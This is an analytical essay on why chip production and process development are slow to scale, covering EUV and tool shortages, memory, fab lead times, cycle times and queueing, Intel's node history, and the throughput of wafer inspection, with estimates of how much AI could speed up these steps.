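The shortage extends beyond EUV machines. Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, told Dwarkesh Patel that with today's global stock of tools Intel could only double its leading-edge wafer production. *2045年的芯片长什么样？*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙, presents this as a worldwide estimate. In its version, Patel asked whether the available tools could raise leading-edge output tenfold, and Ranade said they could only about double it. If chips did not improve, threefold annual growth would exhaust that doubling in less than eight months.

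Ranade sees severe shortages of every kind of tool. Once engineers have settled a process, they cannot simply use a different machine for one of its steps, so a fab with enough EUV machines may still sit idle because it lacks an etching machine. Intel tries to reduce the problem by reusing tools, and Ranade thinks about 80% of the tools for its 18A process could also be used for its successor, 14A.

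Accounts differ on whether ASML's suppliers limit its output. Dylan Patel blames both ASML and its suppliers, especially Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limited its output, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). In October 2026, however, Fouquet told investors that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limit. Both statements may be true, because Zeiss opened the first of its new buildings between them. But ASML would not want to alarm investors, and it would need still more mirrors to expand beyond its present plans.

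In July, TSMC did not expect a lack of equipment to hold back its expansion. But Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that in December TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, blamed the lack of wafers on tool shortages, with the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials present. His explanation fits what ASML and Intel say, though he also had an interest in telling customers that TSMC was not to blame.

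### Memory and packaging

The fast memory in an AI chip's package takes more wafers than the processors do, nearly three to one in Patel's gigawatt example. Memory also needs EUV. Of the example's 2 million EUV passes, the 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million and the few 5 nm wafers for about 0.1 million at most, so memory must account for most of the remaining 0.8 million. Processor and memory factories therefore compete for the same EUV machines.

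Ranade thinks the shortage of memory is worse than the shortage of processors. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again, which is consistent with this view. Memory makers are now expanding quickly, and Statementdog reports that ASML expects its sales of machines for making memory to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for machines for making advanced processors. A better processor design does little to relieve the memory shortage unless it also needs less memory.

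The industry can sometimes clear a bottleneck fast, as it did with packaging. A few years ago the main limit on AI chips was CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and memory close together in one package. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, so new capacity took less time to build, and the main limit moved first to electricity and data centres and then to the chips themselves. This record is a reason to doubt forecasts that any one bottleneck will last, but packaging, electricity and data centres all had shorter lead times than fabs or EUV machines.

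### How long new capacity takes

The table compares some of these lead times. The data centre and fab figures are from Dylan Patel, and the tool delivery time is from Ranade.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Amazon's fastest data centres | 8 months |
| Chipmaking tools, from order to delivery | 18 months |
| A fab | 2 to 3 years |
| First phase of ASML's new Eindhoven campus, Netherlands | over 2 years |
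| First new Zeiss building in Oberkochen, Germany | 4 years |

Some of this work can overlap, because a chipmaker can order tools while its fab is being built. By Ranade's figures, tools ordered in October 2026 would arrive in 2028, and a company that also needed a new building would wait until nearly the end of the decade.

Companies hesitate to build fabs because overbuilding is expensive. Ranade says that about 80% of a fab's costs are fixed once it exists, so an idle fab costs nearly as much as a busy one, and that the price of building one doubles every four to five years. Intel has made the opposite mistake of building too little. James (2026) recounts in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Ranade admits that Intel would have invested more a year earlier had it known how demand would turn out.

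Demand may still fall short of expectations. The Jefferies analyst Janardan Menon warned in October that trouble financing AI projects, or finding power for data centres, could hurt ASML. ASML now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is also holding off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, although some customers want to place them.

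### Terafab

Musk has responded to the shortage by planning a chip factory called Terafab. It is being built in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. Musk says Intel will make the chips with its 14A process, as Wccftech's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan spills the beans on Elon Musk's problem solving* reports. The project had not produced any chips by October 2026.

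Dylan Patel says Musk wants Terafab to make a million wafers a month. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, as 3 nm wafers do, Terafab would need about 400 EUV machines, more than exist now. Ranade told Dwarkesh Patel that a project like this can get more power, water and materials but not more tools. So for the next few years, Terafab would mostly buy machines that would otherwise have gone to other chipmakers.

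After that, Terafab could increase the total. Dassen said in July that ASML's expansion plans already took Terafab's needs into account, so a large new customer can persuade toolmakers to build more. A newcomer might also question expensive practices. Ranade suggests, as a thought experiment, letting people eat hamburgers and smoke cigars in a research fab to see how the yield changes, but concedes that no existing chipmaker would try it.

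### Could older factories fill the gap?

If EUV machines are the limit, chipmakers could use processes that don't need them. Chinese factories already make 7 nm chips with older lithography machines, printing some layers in several exposures. Dwarkesh Patel argued for this option in his March interview with Dylan Patel, saying that the world may have about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, and the much newer B100 does only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also apply to the old process. By this argument, converting the old factories might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

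Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much wider, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Transistors made with older processes are bigger, so each chip holds fewer of them and more of the data has to cross the slow connections. Putting several dies in one package helps, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips, but makers of 3 nm chips can do the same.

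Patel supports this with the 20-fold gap between Blackwell and the generation before it. Both generations are made on the same node, so the gap is weak evidence against using old factories. It is better evidence of how much design matters, and some of the design improvements would work at 7 nm. Patel says others would not, but that companies may turn to 7 nm anyway if computing power becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

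Even then, the gain would come only once. If a 7 nm wafer provides a third as much computing power as a 3 nm wafer, converting all the old factories to AI chips would raise production by a third, or about three months of growth at the recent rate. The new chips would also need memory, which is already in short supply. Conversion might be worth doing in an emergency, but it would not restore threefold growth for long.

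### What AI could speed up

AI could help most with improvements that work with machines already in use, such as better chip designs, higher yields, or faster wafer exposure on EUV machines. Engineers still have to test these on real wafers, but they don't have to wait for a new building.

Some of the delay also comes from suppliers doubting their customers' forecasts, and better forecasts might reduce that doubt. Dylan Patel describes a supply chain in which each company plans for a little less than its customer asks for. If five companies in a row each trim the forecast by 10%, the last one builds for only 59% of the demand. But suppliers have lived through booms that ended badly, and they may not be reassured by an AI's prediction that AI will need more chips. Long-term contracts reassure them more. In a July video, ASML (2026) says that chipmakers are now signing long-term agreements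 with their own customers, which encourages the chipmakers to commit to expansion.

Scarce expertise is a harder case. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, and thinks it would take a long time to train more. An AI that had learned what they know could guide many new workers at once, if enough of that knowledge is recorded in writing or measurements. But Zeiss would still have to polish, coat and measure every mirror. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18, so 110 machines need nearly 2,000.

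ASML then assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles and retests it there. This takes many months. Better software might find faults sooner or make some tests unnecessary, and robots might one day speed up assembly.

If Zeiss started another building now and took as long as it did on the last one, the first extra chips would appear about five years later, after the mirrors had been installed in machines and the machines in fabs. Under Burtsev's formula, even a loop with an *R* of 2 could then double its gains at most once every five years. AI could beat that only by speeding up construction and installation, because designing better chips would not make the mirrors arrive any sooner.

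## How long an experiment takes in a chip factory

Testing process changes on real wafers takes time, even when the changes need no new machines. In October 2026 Chris Auth, who leads development of the processes Intel has in manufacturing, told Dwarkesh Patel that Intel's next node, 14A, had been in development for more than three years. Intel was only then settling the final process and the machines that would run it.

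The process has about 2,000 steps. (Intel's *Advancing Chipmaking, 4,000 Steps at a Time* gives 4,000 for the processes Auth manages, so the count may depend on what one calls a step.) Engineers have to tune every step until it gives the same result on thousands of wafers a week. For 80% of the chips to survive all 2,000 steps, each step can spoil only about one chip in 9,000, assuming every step does equal damage.

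Intel plans to begin 14A risk production, an early stage of manufacturing before full volume, in the second half of 2027, and volume production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. In August 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel node since 22 nm, which was at a similar stage around 2010. The comparison is loose because better inspection machines have changed what counts as a defect. Fewer defects also do not translate directly into a higher yield. A fast drop would still be a welcome change for Intel. 高 writes in *英特尔14A传来重大进展* that poor yields delayed the 14 nm node by a year, the first version of 10 nm failed, Intel cancelled 20A, and 18A entered volume production with defects still high.

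Some product design can overlap with process development. In November Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which contains the rules designers follow when laying out a chip for the process. Killian (2026) reports in *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* that Intel had checked the rules against test chips as well as simulations. Customers can therefore start designing products while Intel is still tuning the process.

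### One learning cycle

A typical experiment starts with a defect and a suspected cause. 龙 gives an example from Intel. At one stage the factory grows new crystal on the wafer's surface, and sometimes a patch grows too fast and forms a nodule, which short-circuits its neighbours. Suppose an engineer suspects the growth temperature. Wafers travel through the factory in lots, usually of 25, so the engineer splits a lot and runs 12 wafers at a new temperature and 13 at the old one. Both groups then go through the rest of the process together, so if a later machine drifts out of adjustment, it should affect both alike.

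Machines inspect the wafers along the way, and electrical tests at the end show which chips fail. Engineers can then cut through a failed chip and look at the slice in an electron microscope. If the defect lies between two particular layers, they know roughly which steps could have caused it.

Someone then has to decide whether to adopt the change, drop it or run another test, which means deciding how much risk to take. Kevin Fischer, who makes such decisions at Intel's "Hot Topics" meetings, says that anyone who waits for a complete set of data has waited too long.

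### Why a full run takes months

Chipmakers estimate cycle time by multiplying the number of mask layers by the days each layer takes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 days for the best fabs. The engineering website EmbeddedRelated compared other published figures and estimated 1 to 2 days, probably nearer 2. The table applies these values to a process with 80 layers, about as many as the industry expected a 7 nm process to need without EUV. The last column allows two weeks after each run to study the results and prepare the next one.

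| Days per layer | Length of a full run | Successive runs in a year | With two weeks between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 days | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 80 days | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 160 days | 2.3 | 2.1 |

*Rebuilding Intel* (Patel and Xie, 2023) puts the usual time for a leading-edge wafer at about ten weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a higher figure in 2021, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. EUV shortens the run by reducing the number of exposures, and an ASML manager expected it to save at least a month at 7 nm. Runs take longer when a process is new, which is when engineers have the most to learn. If an experiment changes the printed pattern, engineers also need a new mask, and in 2017 mask makers expected one for 10 or 7 nm to take about nine and a half days.

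If each full run takes ten weeks, with two weeks between runs, Intel could fit in three to five successive runs between November 2026 and the start of risk production on 14A.

Engineers can start a new experimental lot every week while earlier lots are still running, so after the first ten weeks they also get results every week. But each result comes from an experiment they planned ten weeks earlier, without the results of the lots started just before it.

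The industry association also says that it takes about 24 weeks to bring a process up to good yields and high volume. That is too short for two successive 14-week runs, so most of the learning must come from overlapping lots and from measurements that engineers take before the wafers are finished.

### How queues slow experiments down

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for machines. A rule called Little's law relates the average cycle time to the number of lots inside the fab:

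cycle time = lots in progress / lots started per month

For example, a fab that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in progress has a cycle time of three months. The rule holds whatever order the lots are processed in, as long as the number in progress stays steady. If managers start more lots than the slowest group of machines can handle, output stays the same and the queue gets longer. A long queue also makes mistakes more expensive. If the final test reveals a fault in one of the first steps, nearly all of the 12,000 lots in progress may already have it.

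The length of the queue depends on utilisation, *u*, the share of the time that a machine is busy. In a simple model with one machine and very irregular arrivals and processing times,

average wait = average processing time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

If a step takes an hour, the average wait is 0.7/0.3 hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes, at *u* = 0.7. At *u* = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1, or nine hours. Raising utilisation from 70% to 90% increases output by 29% but triples the total time at the machine, from 3 hours 20 minutes to 10 hours. A machine can't recover the time it loses when no lot is there, and one that is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to work off a queue.

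Real fabs can have shorter waits than this. Under the more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, the average wait would halve if every lot took the same time to process. With ten identical machines serving a single queue, the nine-hour wait falls to about 40 minutes. Breakdowns and maintenance make waits longer. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* describes a study that used a year and a half of factory data to test whether the theoretical relationships hold in a real fab with many products.

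According to a reader's comment under the Semiconductor Engineering article, a good fab usually aims to finish a wafer in two to three times the time it would take with no queues. If so, a ten-week run contains about three and a half to five weeks of processing, and the rest is waiting.

This is why experiments are slow in a fab run for output. Most of the fab's costs are fixed, so its owner wants every machine busy, while a development team wants short queues. Running at 70% of capacity instead of 90% would cut output by 22%, a large loss when customers are short of wafers. Much of the delay therefore comes from a choice about how to use scarce machines. Better scheduling or earlier warning of breakdowns might shorten the queues without reducing output, but neither could make a run shorter than its processing time.

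### What faster learning costs

The most direct way to shorten an experiment is to process its lot ahead of others. Patel and Xie say that a priority batch, or hot lot, can finish in a few weeks instead of ten. At Intel's highest priority level, HotBox 1, every machine takes that lot first, which Fischer compares to clearing a motorway lane for one car. Machines stand idle waiting for the lot to arrive, which slows the rest of the factory, and factory staff are reluctant to allow it. In 2023 Intel's head of corporate planning estimated that the company expedited two to three times as much material as its competitors and lost 8 to 10% of its total output as a result. Expediting also works only for a few lots at a time, since priority lots would otherwise queue behind one another.

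Partial runs, or short flows, avoid most of the wait by leaving out most of the steps. Intel's research laboratory uses them for new structures. To study stacked transistors, for example, it first makes a simple version with one strip of silicon above another. The result may be no better than today's transistors, but it shows whether engineers can wire up the stack. Some materials fail even sooner because they don't stick to the layer below. But a material can pass a short flow and still fail in the full process. A gas used in a later step may change the material's properties, and if engineers can't control the change, they have to give the material up.

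Engineers can learn more from a run by adding test structures to the wafer, which are simple circuits that each check one thing. One example is a chain of thousands of contacts that carries current only if every contact works. A processor can fail for thousands of reasons, but a broken chain points to the contacts. Engineers can test some structures as soon as the first wiring is in place, weeks before the wafer is finished. Test structures take up space that could hold chips for sale, and they reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for.

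Engineers can also try many variants at once. Fischer's team did this with the nodules, testing an extra cleaning step to remove them while looking for their source. But variants have to share the available wafers. In the earlier example of an etching change, engineers needed about 16 wafers of each kind to detect a two-point gain in yield. If they divide a lot of 25 among four variants, with about six wafers each, they can reliably detect only gains of more than three points. To detect smaller gains, they need more lots, which take machine time away from products.

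Simulation can sometimes replace wafers. Intel sent 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids server processor to the factory before it was ready to sell, while AMD usually needs two or three for a similar chip. Patel and Xie heard from former employees that some Intel design teams would rather order a hot lot and look for bugs in the finished chips than complete their simulations. The teams did not pay the full cost of those lots, and Intel has since begun charging them. So how many experiments companies replace with simulation depends on what the experiments cost them. But this evidence concerns bugs in a design, which simulations can find by following known rules of logic. Simulating a new etching process is harder, because engineers may not know all the relevant chemistry.

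### Problems that only full runs or ageing tests reveal

Some faults are so rare that a small experiment will probably miss them. If a fault spoils one wafer in 200, a lot of 25 has a 12% chance of containing a bad one, while a fab that runs 3,000 wafers a week will produce about 15 bad ones a week. Other faults come from differences between machines, or between the same machine on different days, and engineers need many lots to see the pattern. Intel's 18A process may be an example. Its yields had varied from one wafer to the next, and Intel had reportedly solved the problem by July 2026, when the process was already in production (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*).

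High-volume production therefore provides information as well as income. TSMC raised output on its 7 nm and 5 nm processes from zero to 50,000 wafers a month within six months. Patel and Xie argue that this let TSMC find yield improvements early and use them for the rest of the node's life, whereas Intel learned more slowly because it increased production slowly.

A chip that works on its first day may still wear out too soon. Current gradually shifts the atoms in its wires, and insulating films break down. Engineers can't wait ten years to find out, so they speed up the wear with heat and high voltage. For many kinds of wear, the speed-up from heat is

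exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy needed to set off the wear. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks, so it represents about nine years of use. A hotter test would be shorter, but too much heat causes failures that would never occur in normal use. An AI might learn to predict a chip's lifetime from the first signs of wear, but engineers would need long tests to find out whether to trust the predictions.

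### Intel's 10 nm node

Intel planned to introduce its 10 nm process in 2016. *Intel on the Brink of Death* (Patel, Doug and Xie, 2024) says yields were bad and took three years to fix. By the time Intel was shipping 10 nm products in volume, TSMC had sold more than half a million wafers of its 7 nm process and was sending customers samples from its next process.

Intel had tried to shrink its circuits much faster than usual without EUV, which was not ready when Intel defined the node. It therefore used quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four by repeatedly depositing and etching films. It also replaced some copper wiring with cobalt, and moved an electrical contact from beside the working part of the transistor to directly above it.

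Testing several new techniques at once can slow learning because it makes an improvement in any one of them harder to detect. Suppose each of three new techniques leaves only 30% of chips working. Together they leave 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which is about 8 chips on a wafer of 300. If engineers then double the success rate of one technique to 60%, the wafer has about 16 working chips, but a difference of eight chips between two wafers could easily be chance. If the other two techniques already worked perfectly, the same improvement would raise the number from 90 to 180, which would be obvious. Test structures help by measuring each technique separately, but they may miss problems that arise only when the techniques are combined on the same chip.

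Quadruple patterning gave Intel more to learn from each experiment and probably also made each one take longer. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a single pattern made this way, with three more exposures to cut the lines, could take 60 operations.

It is uncertain how much of the delay this explains. Patel and colleagues put much of the blame on Intel's culture and on managers who cut technical staff, and Intel's headcount fell in four of the seven years from 2013 to 2020. Auth says the pace of shrinking, without new tools, put a heavy burden on the process and the engineers. More brilliant engineers could not have made EUV ready in time, but they might have seen that the plan was too ambitious. TSMC's 10 nm process was a smaller step and arrived on schedule.

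Auth says that Intel learned not to put too much innovation into one node. A new technology now has to meet targets for yield, defects and performance before it can move from early research into development. If it misses them, it waits for the next node. Intel's 14A uses second-generation versions of 18A's transistors and power wiring, which fits this lesson and may help explain why its defects are falling quickly.

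Under this rule, a technology that misses its deadline by a month may have to wait years, so speeding up its development slightly could bring it forward by a whole node or not at all. Researchers demonstrated the fin-shaped transistor in 1989, and Intel put it into production in 2011. Its successor, whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, took from 1988 to 2022 to go from demonstration to production. Technical difficulty explains only part of these delays, since Auth says that chipmakers do not adopt such a change until they have to.

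### What faster thinking would gain

Published sources don't show how process engineers divide their time between thinking and waiting, so the table below rests on assumptions. Each cycle includes two weeks for studying results and choosing the next experiment. The waiting time, which includes laboratory work such as cutting and imaging failed chips, is ten weeks for an ordinary full run, three for a priority run and one for a partial run. The last column applies Amdahl's law, with *s* as the share of time spent thinking.

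| Experiment | Thinking | Waiting | *s* | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full run | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| Priority full run | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Partial run | 2 weeks | 1 week | 0.67 | 3 |

Faster thinking helps more when experiments are short. A company that buys a very capable AI but runs its experiments at ordinary priority gets only 20% more cycles a year. If it also gives the experiments priority, a cycle falls from 12 weeks to 3, and the company gets four times as many cycles a year.

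A real problem requires several kinds of experiment. Suppose a team needs six partial runs, two priority runs, one ordinary full run and a six-week ageing test, all in succession. With two weeks of thinking for each of the nine runs, the project takes 46 weeks. If an AI does the thinking instantly, the project takes 28 weeks, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If the AI also chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of partial and priority runs, the project takes 22 weeks, a speed-up of 2.1 times. The full run and the ageing test take up 16 of those 22 weeks.

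Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, said in October 2026 that a good team with AI tools could design the logic of an AI chip in three months, according to 董 in *芯片大佬”Pat Gelsinger*. The team would then wait at least three months for wafers and three more for packaging, and the chip would still have to go into a complete rack of equipment. Gelsinger puts the total wait at nine months. Even if the design took no time, the whole project would be only 1.3 times as fast.

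Better estimates would require a few dates for every experiment in a node's development: when someone proposed it, when the lot started and finished, when engineers found the cause of any failure, and when they decided what to do next. Knowing which experiments depended on earlier results would also help. Fabs already track each lot with software, but they treat their cycle times as trade secrets, and they may not record the time people spend thinking.

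It is harder to find out how many experiments a better engineer would have skipped. A chipmaker could test this on a finished node by giving an AI the records up to a certain date and checking how well it predicts the results of the next lots. The engineers might have been able to skip the runs whose results the AI predicts reliably.

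## What it takes to measure a chip

An engineer who changes a step in chipmaking can't tell whether the change helped until someone measures the result. Suppose a line comes out 0.5 nm too wide, and the microscope's readings of its width scatter by 1 nm. One reading can't show whether the change made the line better or worse. Averaging 16 readings cuts the scatter to 0.25 nm but takes 16 times as long. If every reading is also 0.5 nm too low, averaging won't reveal that error, and the engineer will settle on the wrong width.

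A fab therefore gains little from running more experiments than it can measure. Measurement signals also weaken as features shrink. A ball of silicon 1 nm across contains only 26 atoms, according to the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Metrology* (2023), a guide to the chip industry's future needs from the engineering association IEEE.

### The main instruments

Optical inspection images the wafer with visible or ultraviolet light to find differences between chips that should be identical. It covers a whole wafer quickly and does almost no damage, but IRDS notes that it loses some sensitivity to defects smaller than 20 nm. EUV lithography can leave random breaks and bridges of 10 nm or less in the printed lines, according to *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap*, an article by the Belgian chip research centre imec.

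Scatterometry shines light on a test pattern of identical lines and records how much comes back at many wavelengths or angles. A computer then searches for the line shape that would produce the same signal. The result is an average over many lines, so it is precise, but it can't reveal one broken line among them. The search may also have to fit as many as ten dimensions at once, and a slightly taller, narrower line can give almost the same signal as a shorter, wider one.

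A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and counts the electrons that come off at each point. It can show details about a nanometre across. But the beam shrinks photoresist, and it leaves a charge on insulating materials that distorts the image. A higher-energy beam shows deep structures more clearly but may damage the circuit.

X-rays can measure shapes that light and electrons have trouble reaching. In one method, they pass through the wafer, which is about 750 µm thick, and scatter off a repeating pattern on its surface. The signal grows with the square of the pattern's height, so a structure 100 times taller scatters 10,000 times as strongly. Fabs can already use this method on tall memory structures, but IRDS estimated in 2023 that measuring the much flatter transistors in processors would require X-ray sources at least 100 times brighter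 than commercial laboratory ones.

An atomic force microscope scans the surface with a fine tip. It measures height very well on any material, but the tip wears down and may not fit into a narrow trench. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology And Inspection For The Chiplet Era* reports that Nearfield Instruments has introduced a version with several tips working in parallel.

To see inside a transistor, technicians use an ion beam to cut a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) can then show the rows of atoms. The cut ruins the chip, and each slice shows only one spot, so the method is good for explaining a defect already found but almost useless for finding one.

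| Method | What it shows | Speed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | Defects down to about 20 nm | Whole wafers | Very little |
| Scatterometry | Average shape of many identical lines | Fast, on test patterns | Very little |
| SEM | Surface details of about 1 nm | Slow over large areas | Shrinks resist, charges insulators |
| X-ray scattering | Average shape of repeating patterns | Fast for tall memory, slow for processors | Little, though effects on resist are uncertain |
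| Atomic force microscope | Height of a surface to under 1 nm | About 1 µm² a second per tip | Light contact, worn tips |
| TEM | Rows of atoms inside a device | Hours or days per slice | Destroys the chip |

Fabs combine these methods because none offers both speed and high resolution. However, *In-Line 3D SEM Metrology Data for 3D Technology Inflections*, a SEMICON Korea conference abstract, describes measurements of buried features that used to take days in a laboratory and now take hours in the fab.

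### A whole wafer in 5 nm pixels

An electron microscope could in principle inspect everything on a wafer. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², which is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pixels if each pixel is 5 nm wide. At a billion pixels a second, one picture takes

2.8 × 10¹⁵ / 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 33 days

The fastest microscopes can image close to a billion pixels a second. ZEISS sells one with 91 beams that takes around three hours to image a square centimetre in 3.5 nm pixels, or about 760 million pixels a second. Imaging a whole wafer with it would take 88 days and produce more than 6 million gigabytes of data. Adding beams increases the speed, and Dirk Zeidler of Carl Zeiss has described a 331-beam microscope that is over three times as fast as earlier ones.

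In production, though, a leading fab allows a little less than two hours for an inspection, according to Michael Yu of the inspection company PDF Solutions, in Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes*. The 33-day picture takes about 400 times as long and covers one layer out of dozens.

The picture also has to be clear enough to use. Electrons arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive *N* electrons is typically off by √*N*. With 100 electrons per pixel the noise is 10% of the signal, and with 400 it is 5%. Halving that percentage takes four times as many electrons, so with the same beam the picture would then take 131 days.

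A stronger beam would save time, but electrons repel one another, and too many in one beam blur its focus. Splitting the current among many beams avoids the blur, but each square nanometre still receives four times as many electrons, which damage a delicate surface. Extra microscopes can therefore speed up inspection without reducing the damage done by taking a clearer picture.

Noise is a bigger problem when there are so many pixels. If the software flags any pixel whose brightness is at least five standard deviations from normal, ordinary bell-curve noise in 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pixels would exceed that threshold in one direction about 800 million times. Reducing this to about two false alarms per wafer requires a threshold of about eight standard deviations. With 100 electrons per pixel, a defect then has to change the brightness by 80% to be flagged. Real inspection software does better by analysing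 groups of neighbouring pixels.

An imec experiment shows roughly how much longer a more sensitive inspection takes. *Trends in e-beam Metrology and Inspection* (Lorusso, 2023) compares two settings of an electron-beam machine on a pattern with lines every 32 nm. The sensitive setting took 105 hours per square millimetre and the fast one took 7.5, but the fast setting was 12% less sensitive to breaks and 24% less sensitive to bridges. At these speeds, a whole wafer would take about 850 years at the sensitive setting and about 60 years at the fast one.

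### Ruling out one failure in ten billion

Fabs need to detect very rare failures because a chip has so many parts. If one contact in ten billion fails, a chip with ten billion contacts has one failure on average. Assuming failures are independent and any one ruins the chip, about 37% of chips work.

Suppose an inspector checks *n* contacts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the inspector needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

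*n* ≈ 3/*p*

For a failure rate of one in ten billion, that means inspecting 30 billion contacts without finding a fault. If the contacts are 50 nm apart in both directions, they cover 75 mm². At a billion 5 nm pixels a second, scanning that area takes 50 minutes. At the speeds in Lorusso's experiment, it takes 23 days on the fast setting and 11 months on the sensitive one.

The fast setting is better for this job because the machine works 14 times as fast. If that setting catches only 76% of failures, the inspector can compensate by checking 1.3 times as many contacts. But the inspector has to know what share of failures it misses, and more scanning will not help with a kind of defect it cannot detect at all.

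Engineers usually want to compare two versions of a process, which takes more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of one in ten billion from a rate of two in ten billion, they need about 230 billion contacts from each version. An AI that suggests a better process would not change this requirement unless it could also suggest a faster way to tell whether the process worked.

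A finished chip provides such a sign, because an electrical test quickly exercises billions of contacts. Three working chips with ten billion contacts each are enough to rule out the failure rate in this example. Electrical tests therefore detect rare failures far better than microscopes. However, they usually come weeks after the step that caused the problem, and a dead chip doesn't show which contact failed.

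### How fabs avoid looking at everything

Chipmakers commonly scan the whole wafer optically, then examine suspicious places with an electron microscope. This method misses defects too small or too deep to affect the light.

An electron beam can also test electrical connections. In this technique, called voltage contrast, a contact that connects properly to the silicon below can replace the electrons it loses, so it looks bright. A broken contact builds up charge and looks dark, even if the break is far below the surface. The machine can use large pixels because it only has to measure each contact's brightness. ASML's *HMI eScan 430* gives a speed of up to 1,000 mm² an hour for this kind of scan, which would cover about 3% of a wafer in two hours.

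Fabs can speed up inspection further by skipping places that don't matter. PDF Solutions uses the chip's design to find the contacts where a failure would be visible, and its machine points the electron beam only at those. *eProbe Update DirectScan Technology Application and Adoption* (De, 2025) puts the speed at billions of test points an hour, 20 to 100 times faster than an ordinary single-beam machine when the points are sparse. The company's earlier paper, *Advanced High Throughput e-Beam Inspection with DirectScan* (Strojwas, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2022), gives inspection times for a whole wafer.

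| Inspection | Published speed | Time for a whole wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Lorusso, sensitive setting | 105 hours per mm² | 850 years |
| Lorusso, fast setting | 7.5 hours per mm² | 60 years |
| ZEISS, 91 beams, 3.5 nm pixels | 3 hours per cm² | 88 days |
| ASML eScan 430, voltage contrast | up to 1,000 mm² an hour | 3 days |
| Strojwas and colleagues, chosen points, smallest features | – | 22 hours |
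| Strojwas and colleagues, chosen points, larger features | – | 4 hours |

The times get shorter down the table mostly because the jobs get narrower, so a machine near the bottom could miss a defect that one near the top would catch. A fab that can spare only two to four hours can also divide the 22-hour scan among about ten wafers.

Strojwas and colleagues used their machine to test a change to a 7 nm process. They scanned about 22 billion patterns on a wafer made the old way and the same number on a wafer made the new way. In the worst group of patterns, the failure rate fell from 11.3 to 0.8 per billion (about 27 failures to 2), which is too large a difference to be chance. In another group, the rate rose from 0.9 to 2.8 per billion (about 4 failures to 12), which is weaker evidence that the change caused a new problem near the wafer's edge. A third group had no failures on either wafer,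 but it contained only 60 million patterns, so the true rate on either wafer could still be as high as 50 per billion.

The ordinary test at the end of production could barely detect the change. Strojwas and colleagues report that the change raised yield by more than 5%, but yield varied by more than that from wafer to wafer, so the fab would have needed many more lots to confirm the increase. The inspection found the effect at the layer where it happened, within about a day. The company that sells the machine chose the example and compared only one wafer of each kind. Still, this is good evidence that a better measurement can replace months of experiments.

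Fabs also use test structures to catch breaks and bridges. Current flows through a long, snaking wire only if the wire is unbroken, and between two combs with interlocking teeth only if something bridges the gap. According to I-Connect007, imec has used such structures to find random defects in lines printed with high-aperture EUV. One electrical reading tests the entire wire. If there is a break, an electron beam can then locate it, because the wire's brightness in the image changes at that point.

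Such structures can fit in space the product doesn't use. Strojwas and colleagues say that 5 to 15% of the area in a chip's logic circuits is usually empty. They put 105 million test structures into the gaps of one 7 nm chip. A wafer with 300 such chips would hold about 31 billion, roughly the number needed to rule out a failure rate of one in ten billion. But these structures covered dozens of types of failure, so there were far fewer for each type.

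Many-beam machines may let fabs inspect more of the real product. ASML's *HMI eScan 1100* describes a 25-beam machine that works up to 15 times as fast as a single-beam one. In its 2025 annual report, ASML judged its many-beam machines mature enough for chipmakers to consider them for high-volume production, and expected wider use in 2026. Because fabs can buy more of these machines, the inspection shortage is partly a matter of money and floor space, which makes it easier to relieve than the wait for a wafer to pass through hundreds of steps.

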